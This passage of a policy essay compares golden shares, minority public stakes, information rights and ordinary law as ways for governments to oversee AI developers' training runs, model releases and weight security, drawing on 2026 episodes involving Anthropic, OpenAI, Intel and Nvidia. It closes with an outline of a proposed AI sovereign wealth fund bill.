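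What the companies want in return also matters. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a bad bargain, because 5% is either a share of hype or far too little to cover the damage. The sums per person support the second complaint, but even a small stake is worth taking if the government gives up nothing, such as taxes, to get it. As president, Joe Biden proposed raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28%. That would give the public another 7% of a profitable developer's pre-tax profit, nearly twice what a 5% stake would bring.

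## Which rights serve safety and security oversight

Neither a tax nor a 5% stake would let a government stop an AI developer from releasing a dangerous model. That takes power over the company's decisions, and these matter most for safety and security:

- starting a large training run, or pausing one that is already under way;
- using a new model inside the company, for example to write software or do research, before outsiders have access to it;
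- releasing a model to the public, or withdrawing it;
- protecting the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy;
- selling the company or its models to foreigners, or moving abroad.

A release or a sale happens on a known date, so a government can require the company to ask for approval first. Internal use is harder to catch, because staff may start trying out a model while it is still in training. Theft of a model's weights usually follows from many small choices about passwords, staff and data centres, so there may be no single decision to forbid.

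A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but once it has published the weights or a thief has stolen them, it can't get the copies back. A pause in training is reversible but expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The company would presumably owe much of that rent even if it trained nothing.

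### How each right performs

| Decision | 5% of the votes | One board seat | Golden share with listed vetoes | Information rights | Ordinary law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | No say | A voice, if the board discusses it | Can block a start; a pause needs special wording | Advance warning | Can require a licence or order a pause |
| Internal use | No say | A voice, if the board discusses it | Only with a careful definition | Often the only way to find out | Can require reports and set limits |
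| Public release | No say | A voice, if the board discusses it | Can block it | Time to test the model | Can require tests, forbid or withdraw |
| Protection of weights | No say | Can ask questions | Little use | Can reveal weaknesses | Can set standards and punish failures |
| Foreign sale or move | A few votes | One vote | Can block it | Advance warning | Can block it |

A 5% vote is almost useless for safety and security oversight, because shareholders don't vote on training runs or releases. They do vote on mergers, but at Anthropic the founders could decide a merger alone. Their special share and personal holdings (using Bercea's figures for the holdings) together give them about 61% of the votes. A director would at least hear about the largest projects, because the board has to approve their funding, but managers may settle the details of a release without a board vote.

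A golden share would do better if its drafters could define precisely which decisions it covers. A veto over training runs, for instance, needs a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company might stay below such a limit by splitting the work into stages, and better methods could make a smaller run just as dangerous.

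A veto over new decisions also can't stop something already happening. To let the state stop a training run under way, the charter would have to require consent to continue past certain points. The same is true of releases. When the US government objected to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was already on sale, so a veto over its launch would have come too late. The government would have needed a clause requiring continuing consent to keep the model available.

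Information rights don't stop anything by themselves, but the other instruments depend on them. A government can get information without owning shares. For example, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### What no share supplies

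Someone in the government has to understand the test results. Trump's designee for the U.S. Steel golden share, an under secretary of commerce, can ask what a plant closure would do to jobs and steel supply. An official with the same role for an AI developer would have to judge whether a particular way around a model's safeguards gives attackers anything new, which takes technical staff and access to the model. The US government has some technical staff and model access at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and at the National Security Agency (NSA), but a golden share in a developer would not add to either.

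The government also needs the information early. A director who relies on quarterly board papers may learn of a new model weeks after the company's staff began using it. Evaluators inside the company, or a duty to report when a model reaches a certain level of ability, would give a government earlier notice than a board seat.

Shares also cover only the companies that issue them. If the United States held golden shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, it would still have no veto at Google or at a start-up founded next year. Anthropic argued in its statement that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws as Fable. If so, a veto over Fable alone would have done little for security. Neither American shareholdings nor American law could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights in China, although a law could limit their use in the United States.

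### The American interventions of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how much it could control without owning shares. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing AI models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the NSA runs the classified tests, and describes the order as the administration's first direct step into evaluating such models before release.

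Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. It directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls to regulate a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

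The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The government believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the finder as Amazon. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, so if Amazon influenced the government's decision, it did so through its technical access and contacts.

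The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which appeared after Bloomberg published the text, is more sceptical. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from all countries.

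The harder legal problem is whether using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best counterargument is probably that a rival can use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the Harvard essay points out that the rules already exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing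 law didn't cover it.

A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but judges may never rule on the challenge because Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to a letter quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The agreement gave the government a say in later releases, much as a golden share might have, but without a charter that lists its powers.

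The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had even less legal basis. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, states that the government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that OpenAI had told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to this as a long-term arrangement, and that it began the public release on 9 July, after the administration had approved it.

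The request to OpenAI had no legal force, but the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier gave OpenAI good reason to take it seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later made the same connection when he told a congressional committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, S&P Global reports.

These tools are powerful but leave gaps. Export controls kept foreign staff away from two Anthropic models, but they wouldn't have stopped the company's American staff from using the models internally or starting to train the next one. They also don't require the company to guard its weights well, and a court might find that they don't cover remote access.

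### Europe's powers and the laws of American states

The European Commission has a clearer mandate. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require access to it, including its source code. It can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

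This covers release and security far better than any minority stake would, and it applies to a developer from any country that offers its model in Europe. But the Commission doesn't approve models before release. The act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, although a provider's duty to manage risks can reach back into development. If a company trained a model in the United States and used it only there, European officials would have little power to intervene. The act also excludes national security, because EU member states keep that responsibility.

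American states have mostly tried to get better information. Illinois has a law on outside audits of AI developers, based on the state's ordinary power to regulate business. An independent auditor can check whether a company keeps its safety promises without giving state officials access to every trade secret. But audits happen only at intervals, and a bad report doesn't by itself stop a training run or a release. Congress could also override state laws on AI. California's 2025 law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a decision that most other rules don't cover.

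### Anthropic's trust

Companies have also given control to bodies meant to protect a public mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to having control without a financial claim. Its single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, but carries no economic rights and generally no other vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company.

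The trust's power grew in stages. Under the original design, it would choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic has been a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules since its listing in November 2026 because of the trust's majority, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. New share issues don't dilute the trust's right to choose directors.

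Anthropic's trust cannot itself veto a release or dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the directors it elects to act, or replace them, which could take longer than a dispute over a new model allows. The founders elect the other directors, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a serious check on outside investors but a weaker one on a dangerous plan that the founders and staff support. On the same reading, it would gain real control once enough founders had left.

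There is good evidence that the trust has changed who sits on the board. In 2025, for example, it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who is now the lead independent director. There is no clear public evidence that it has delayed a release or stopped a training run. The dispute over Fable would have been an obvious occasion to step in, since the government says it first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, but Anthropic's statement doesn't mention the trust. This lack of evidence proves little, because managers may drop a plan when they expect the board to object, and outsiders would never hear of it.

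### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has both control and cash-flow rights. It appoints and can remove OpenAI's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation also received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Halting a profitable model would therefore reduce the foundation's own wealth, a concern Anthropic's trustees don't have.

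The most specific safety powers came from two public officials who owned no shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI has its legal home, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Before they agreed to let it proceed, they obtained several commitments:

- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own rules would allow it.
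- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' profits aside.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee's formal power to halt a release is stronger than any power Anthropic's trust has. The attorneys general can enforce the commitments but cannot order a halt themselves. The committee decides whether a model is safe enough, and it is not very independent of the company. When the structure took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

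It isn't clear whether the committee has ever used this power against management's wishes. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had halted a release or demanded changes, citing confidentiality. The best-known use of the nonprofit's control was in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The nonprofit had full legal control of the company but couldn't run it without its staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back and most of that board was on its way out.

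The attorneys general have a better record of changing decisions. OpenAI abandoned its plan to take its business out of the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with them. They succeeded because OpenAI needed them not to object. That leverage was strongest while the restructuring was pending, and they will have less of it in a dispute over a single model.

### A golden share or a statute

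A government that wants a reliable say over safety could ask a developer for a golden share or pass a law. A golden share seems faster, but only once the government holds it. The U.S. government could insist on one at U.S. Steel because Nippon Steel needed its approval to buy the company, but a healthy AI developer might see no reason to agree. A new law can also take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. But a government can act within hours under an existing law, as Anthropic's experience showed.

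A better argument for the golden share is that a charter can be tailored to one company, naming its data centres and models and setting conditions that would make no sense for any other. Licences issued under a statute can be tailored too, though. American nuclear plants all operate under the same law, but each has its own licence with technical limits written for that plant. A regulator could license large training runs in the same way and revise the conditions as models changed, whereas changing a charter normally takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote.

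Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publicly explaining how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers. But officials may also use secrecy to hide weak reasons. A golden share makes this easy, because an official can refuse consent, or threaten to, by phone. The letter to Anthropic was also private, however, and Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to. A statute can at least require officials to give written reasons by a deadline, as Belgium's rules did.

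Courts could check the use of a golden share mainly by comparing it with the charter. If the charter required consent for any release, the company would find it hard to challenge a refusal, however bad the reason. Judges can usually strike down an agency's arbitrary decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that law doesn't cover the president if he holds the veto himself, as Trump does at U.S. Steel. Congress also exempted export control decisions from this kind of review. A company can argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't easily argue that Commerce misjudged the danger. A statute therefore protects a company from arbitrary decisions only if Congress writes that protection into it.

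The main reason to prefer a statute is the risk of abuse. A golden share applies to one company, so an official who wants a favour, or dislikes the chief executive's politics, can easily use it to apply pressure. Singling out one developer is more conspicuous under a law that covers them all. The Fable case shows that broad laws still carry some of this risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had already cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that it had been right to do so. The order may still have been a sincere response to a security risk, but outsiders couldn't tell without a published standard.

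Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has an obvious interest in clear limits on the government's power over it. But OpenAI also asked for a "repeatable process" when it limited GPT-5.6, and both Republicans and Democrats on the committee asked Kessler whether his bureau should write clearer rules. Congress has not passed a licensing law with published criteria, technical staff and quick access to a court, which would meet most of these concerns.

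Until it does, the case for a golden share is strongest for foreign sales and relocation, where the decisions are rare and easy to define. Existing law already covers much of this, since the president can block a foreign takeover on security grounds, as Biden did with U.S. Steel. The law leaves more of a gap for model weights, because in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have put them on the export control list. A golden share could forbid a developer to move its weights abroad without the government's consent. But a new export rule could do the same for every American developer at once, and the government wouldn't have to bargain with any of them.

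## The state as shareholder and regulator of the same company

The US Commerce Department owns the government's shares in Intel. It also runs the export controls that limit which advanced chips Intel may sell to China, so it can raise or lower the value of its own holding. The shares should rise if the department grants licences freely or treats Intel better than its rivals, and may fall if it enforces the rules strictly.

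A public stake in an AI developer would create the same conflict. Suppose the public owned 5% of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, and regulators withdrew a model, cutting the company's value by a tenth. The public's shares would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12 per resident. The officials who managed the shares would probably bring up this loss, even though it would be a poor reason to leave a dangerous model on sale. If citizens received yearly payments from the stake, some voters might also object to the withdrawal.

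### A simple model of the conflict

The model here is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An official must decide whether a developer may release a new AI system. The release would earn the company's shareholders *G* and cause expected harm *H* to the public, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The official counts only the state's share of the gain, *a*, and gives the harm a weight *w*. An official who counts all of the harm has a *w* of 1. The weight is lower if the official cares less about harm to foreigners, for example, or harm that will appear only after the next election. The official approves the release when

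$$aG > wH$$

Leaving aside what users gain and rivals lose, the release is worth allowing when *G* is greater than *H*.

| State's share (*a*) | Weight on harm (*w*) | Gain (*G*) | Harm (*H*) | *aG* | *wH* | Official's decision | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Refuse | Approve |
| 0% | 1 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0 | $0.1 billion | Refuse | Approve |
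| 50% | 0.2 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | Approve | Refuse |
| 5% | 0.2 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | Refuse | Refuse |

An official who counts all of the harm from a release but only 5% of the gain will refuse it even when the gain is ten times the harm. An official with no stake in the gain, as under a golden share, will refuse even when the gain is a hundred times the harm.

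An official wrongly approves a release only if they give the harm little weight. If the state owns half of the company, a weight of 0.2 is low enough for the official to approve a release that does twice as much harm as good. If the state owns 5%, the weight would have to be below 0.025. A small stake is therefore a fairly weak temptation by itself. The official gets every case right only if the weight *w* equals the state's share *a*, and nobody can design a stake to match an official's private priorities.

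The 21% corporate tax already gives the government an interest in every developer's profits, and adding a 5% stake would increase that interest by just under a fifth. But owning shares can also give the government a reason to favor one developer over another, which the tax mostly doesn't. If a customer switches from OpenAI to Google, the Treasury can tax Google's profit instead, but a government that owns shares only in OpenAI loses from the switch. It might then give OpenAI more contracts, or test OpenAI's models sooner than a rival's. Holding 5% of each leading developer through a fund would remove the reason to favor one of them over another, but the fund would still lose if a start-up outside it won the customer.

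A government that owned shares in competing companies would also lose from a price war among them. American Action Forum's *AI*, an essay from a centre-right think tank, warns that government directors at competing developers would all represent the same shareholder and might steer the whole industry instead of helping each company compete. American law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The concern is much weaker if the government has no board seats.

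### Evidence from public utilities

Public bodies seem to break some rules more often than private companies that do the same work. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under two American environmental laws. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities (89% government-owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. They controlled for factors including size, local poverty and the state where each facility operated.

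| Outcome | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or improperly treated water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any penalty after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
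| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages for violations are relative to the average, so they can make small gaps look large. Public ownership raised the chance of either kind of air violation by only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added all the other types of large air polluter to their analysis, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on penalties is even weaker, since only the gap in fines is clearly larger than chance would explain.

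By contrast, Earnhart and Jacobson's study of wastewater treatment facilities, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, found that government-owned facilities outside the municipal sewage system had fewer pollution violations than private ones. In most of the results, government-owned facilities also responded more strongly to enforcement. Public managers may care about their environmental record for reasons other than money.

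Konisky and Teodoro attribute their results mainly to politics. The manager of a public utility may need politicians to approve higher charges before the utility can afford new equipment. A regulator cannot realistically close the only water supplier in a town, and a fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption from Congress.

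Little of this applies to an AI developer with a 5% public stake. Private investors would own the other 95%, and the company could raise money without asking a city council. The government would profit from fining it. If OpenAI paid a $1 billion fine to the Treasury, the public's shares would lose only roughly $50 million in value. The government would have a stronger financial reason to avoid measures that hurt the company without raising revenue, such as ordering it to withdraw a model. The study didn't test that motive directly, because local governments owned most of the public power plants and water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules.

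European telephone companies are a closer comparison, because national governments owned shares in them while national regulators set the prices they could charge competitors. A new company had to pay the former monopoly to connect calls to the monopoly's customers. A high charge helped the former monopoly and made it harder for the new company to compete. Among the 15 countries then in the European Union, these charges were higher between 1997 and 2003 where the government owned more of the former monopoly.

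The comparison uses 101 yearly observations of the charge for local calls and adjusts for the share of people living in cities, where networks are cheaper to run. It also scores each regulator on 12 signs of independence from the government, such as fixed terms for its members, funding from industry fees instead of the state budget, and a duty to report to parliament as well as ministers. State ownership raised the charges less where the regulator was more independent. Countries differ in many ways that are hard to measure, so ownership may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern is what one would expect if governments protected their own companies.

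The stakes averaged 41% over the period, much larger than those OpenAI has discussed. In 1998, only Italy's, at 5%, was close to the size OpenAI has discussed. Rivals also had to use the old monopoly's network, whereas a new AI developer can reach customers without OpenAI's permission. The study is therefore better evidence that the regulator should be independent than that a 5% stake would distort the regulator's decisions.

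In the telephone case, a government that plans to sell its shares soon has an extra reason to keep their price high. A fund that sold a tenth of its shares every year would have that reason every year, but the price on any single date would matter less to it than if it sold everything at once.

### Pressure on Intel and Nvidia

The model assumes that an official makes a formal decision, but much of governments' influence over companies is informal. In December 2024, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, described the company's signed agreement for up to $7.8 billion in grants as "ironclad". Three months later, Trump asked Congress to scrap the law behind the grants. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and asked for another $850 million that it said it had already earned.

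On 7 August, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past business ties to China. They met at the White House on 11 August. Intel's board approved the government's stake on 22 August, and Tan kept his job. According to CBS News, Trump said he suggested the 10% stake to Tan, who agreed.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, calls this extortion in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). He is suing the directors and the Commerce Department to have the shares cancelled, arguing that no law allowed the government to acquire them and that the threats left the directors unable to judge the deal independently. These are his allegations, and the defendants dispute at least which court should hear them. The department moved the case from Delaware's Court of Chancery to a federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10%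 Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

The board papers that emerged from the lawsuit support part of his account. Primack reports that, besides the warning that a refusal would have consequences, they record advice to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", which might help Intel, "including with customers". If officials did persuade companies to buy from Intel because the government owned part of it, they would be favouring one chipmaker over its competitors, as critics of public stakes fear.

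The government has also influenced Nvidia, in which it owns no shares. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He has said that he didn't believe she was an intelligence asset and that he gave her no confidential information. The board began looking for a successor and ruled out his return, according to Mint. But on 23 November it unanimously reinstated him. By then Trump had contacted the company personally and senior officials had assured the board that Huang's return posed no security risk, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*.

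The directors may also have changed their minds for other reasons, such as Huang's record at Nvidia. But choosing the chief executive is probably a board's most important power, and the White House seems to have had more influence over that choice at Nvidia than the votes attached to its Intel shares would give it.

Within a day of Huang's return, Trump was talking publicly about a stake in Nvidia. On 1 December the news site Semafor quoted White House officials saying that people should take the idea seriously. The government had not yet raised it with the company, and the stake's size and terms were unknown, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has not received grants like Intel's that the government could convert into shares.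 The government would have to pay for the stake or offer something else. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its advanced chips in China, so a deal could easily look like an exchange of shares for permission to export.

Trump also has a personal interest in Nvidia. CBS News reports that financial disclosures show he owns shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says outside financial institutions manage his investments independently. But an official who knows he owns $50 million of a company's shares also knows that a 10% rise in the price will make him $5 million richer, whoever manages them. That conflict exists even if the government never buys a share, and separating the government's cash-flow and control rights would not remove it.

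### Whether a passive stake stays passive

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute doubt that the government can own part of a company and leave it alone. They argue that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares. Officials who buy software may favor the company that the government partly owns, and a president may pressure companies while claiming to protect the public's investment. None of this requires a vote or a board seat, so a promise not to use either wouldn't prevent it.

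The company can also use its government shareholder to its advantage. American Action Forum expects government-backed AI developers to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. It adds that businesses might choose an AI product to please the White House, even if another product is better.

Supporters of passive stakes can reply that governments also put pressure on companies in which they own no shares, such as Nvidia and Anthropic. Huddleston and DeHaven themselves write that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to change its product to suit the military. The government could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier instead. It had no shares in Anthropic then, or in June 2026, when it made the company cut off foreign users from two of its models.

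This reply is convincing about the government's power, most of which comes from contracts, licences, grants and investigations. A passive stake probably adds little to that power. The reply is less convincing about how the government will want to use it. A regulator with no shares in OpenAI has little financial reason to treat it better than Google, but a government stake may create one. Shares may also make interference easier to defend, because shareholders often call the chief executive and officials can say they are doing the same.

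It is hard to tell how much a public stake changes the way officials treat a company. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without one, but the government tends to buy into companies it already considers important. Intel would probably have received special attention from Washington anyway, because it is one of the few companies that can make advanced chips in the United States.

### Designs that keep the rights apart

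The simplest way to limit a government's influence as a shareholder is to give it non-voting stock. Paisner complains that Intel's board could have done this, but instead issued the government ordinary shares and required it to vote as the board recommends. The difference could decide a close board election. Suppose the government owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the other shareholders vote 47 to 43 to replace the directors. The directors lose if the government's shares have no votes, but win 53 to 47 if the government has to support the board.

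Non-voting stock avoids this problem, but the government still has a financial interest in the company, and its officials can still phone the company. If the shares gain votes when somebody else buys them, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do, the government could also sell a large block to an investor it trusts to vote the way it wants.

The government could also cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, which fund managers sometimes call mirror voting. In the same election, it would cast about 5.2 of its votes against the directors and 4.8 for them, so the directors would still lose. This suits a government that already owns ordinary shares and doesn't want to exchange them. But if the founders cast most of the other votes, most of the government's votes will follow theirs, even on a deal that enriches the founders at other shareholders' expense. The agreement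 could prevent this by requiring the government to copy only the votes of shareholders with no personal interest in the proposal.

A government can also hand its votes to independent trustees. During the financial crisis, three trustees held almost 80% of the votes in the insurer AIG for the benefit of the US Treasury. Trustees can use their judgement, so they could oppose a founder's self-serving deal that a mirror vote would support. Their independence depends on who appoints them and who can dismiss them. All three AIG trustees had ties to the Federal Reserve system, which had lent AIG the rescue money and set up the trust. Long, fixed terms would help, but they would also benefit a president who appointed loyal trustees at the start.

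Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, may generally own no more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company. The fund votes its shares, but a holder of that size normally needs support from other investors to win. The fund also invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government is rarely the main regulator of the companies in which the fund invests. An American fund could copy the 10% limit, but if it invested in American AI developers, the same government would own shares in the companies and regulate them. If those companies were huge, even a 10% stake would give the government a large financial interest in them.

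Putting ownership and regulation in different agencies deals with the conflict more directly. Norway did this in 2022, when it moved its Equinor shares from the petroleum ministry to the trade ministry, so the ministry in charge of oil policy no longer managed the state's stake in the oil company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends this separation in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises. The guidelines are mainly about companies that a state controls, but the advice makes sense for smaller stakes too.

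The United States has combined the roles of shareholder and regulator at Intel by giving the shares to the Department of Commerce, which runs export controls. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, so it would be a bad place for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury would be better, although it collects taxes and so has a general interest in profits. Dividing the roles between departments still has a weakness, because the president can dismiss the heads of both. Evidence from the European telephone industry suggests that a separate agency also needs protections such as fixed terms and its own funding.

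Finally, a government can hold shares that gain votes only after a defined event. The preferred stock that the US Treasury bought from banks in 2008 normally carried no right to elect directors, but if a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could elect two. Shares in an AI developer could similarly gain votes if the company tried to move abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer, so that the government could oppose a sale that threatened national security.

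If the agreement defines the event that gives the government votes too narrowly, the company can arrange a deal that falls just outside the definition. If the votes depend on a regulator's finding that the company has endangered security, the government can give itself votes by making that finding. The broadest exception in Intel's voting agreement has a similar weakness. The agreement could require a court or an outside arbitrator to confirm that the event had happened, and the votes could expire once the problem was over.

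A government that only wants to share the gains from AI doesn't need voting rights that are triggered by an event. It could hold non-voting stock in a separate fund, much as Kalash proposes, and spread the fund's money across many companies so that it had little stake in any single developer. To limit informal pressure, it could also require officials to publish their contacts with companies in the fund. A president could still call a company privately, but its directors would at least know that he was breaking the rule.

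## Proposals that combine or confuse the two rights

Some proposals would give the state both cash-flow and control rights. The most ambitious is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026. It would put half of every large AI company into a public fund that pays citizens and votes on how the companies behave. Some people in the debate confuse the two rights. They expect safety from a stake that only brings in money, or reject one kind of stake because of the harm another kind has done.

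### How the Sanders bill would work

The bill imposes a one-time tax that companies must pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, so the public would own 100 of 200. Nobody would have to hand over existing shares, but a founder who owned 10% before the tax would own 5% after it. Companies would still owe the 21% corporate tax, so the public's total claim on their pre-tax profits would be

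$$0.21 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.21) \approx 0.60$$

The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers that run AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. It would reach Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the fund would own half of only those operations. Alphabet, for example, would have to separate its AI models from a search engine that now relies on them.

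Whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. New issues therefore could not dilute the fund, but raising money would be very expensive. Suppose a company worth $200 million had 200 shares, half of them in the fund. If it sold 20 new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund 20 more. With 240 shares in total, investors would pay only about $909,000 for each instead of $1 million, and the company would raise $18.2 million. The fund's holding would gain $9.1 million in value and the existing private shareholders would lose the same amount, so half of the money raised would in effect go to the fund. On the same terms, Anthropic's $81 billion listing would have cost its existing private shareholders about $40 billion.

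A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up lists of candidates, the president would choose the seven members from those lists, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020. They could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for one until five years after leaving the commission. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. These rules would make it more independent than an office in the Commerce Department, but a party that held both chambers and the presidency would still have a lot of influence over who was chosen.

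At each company, the commission would elect as many directors as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A government-appointed director normally has to put the company's interests first, but the bill would let these directors pursue those goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

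The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### Why Sanders wants both

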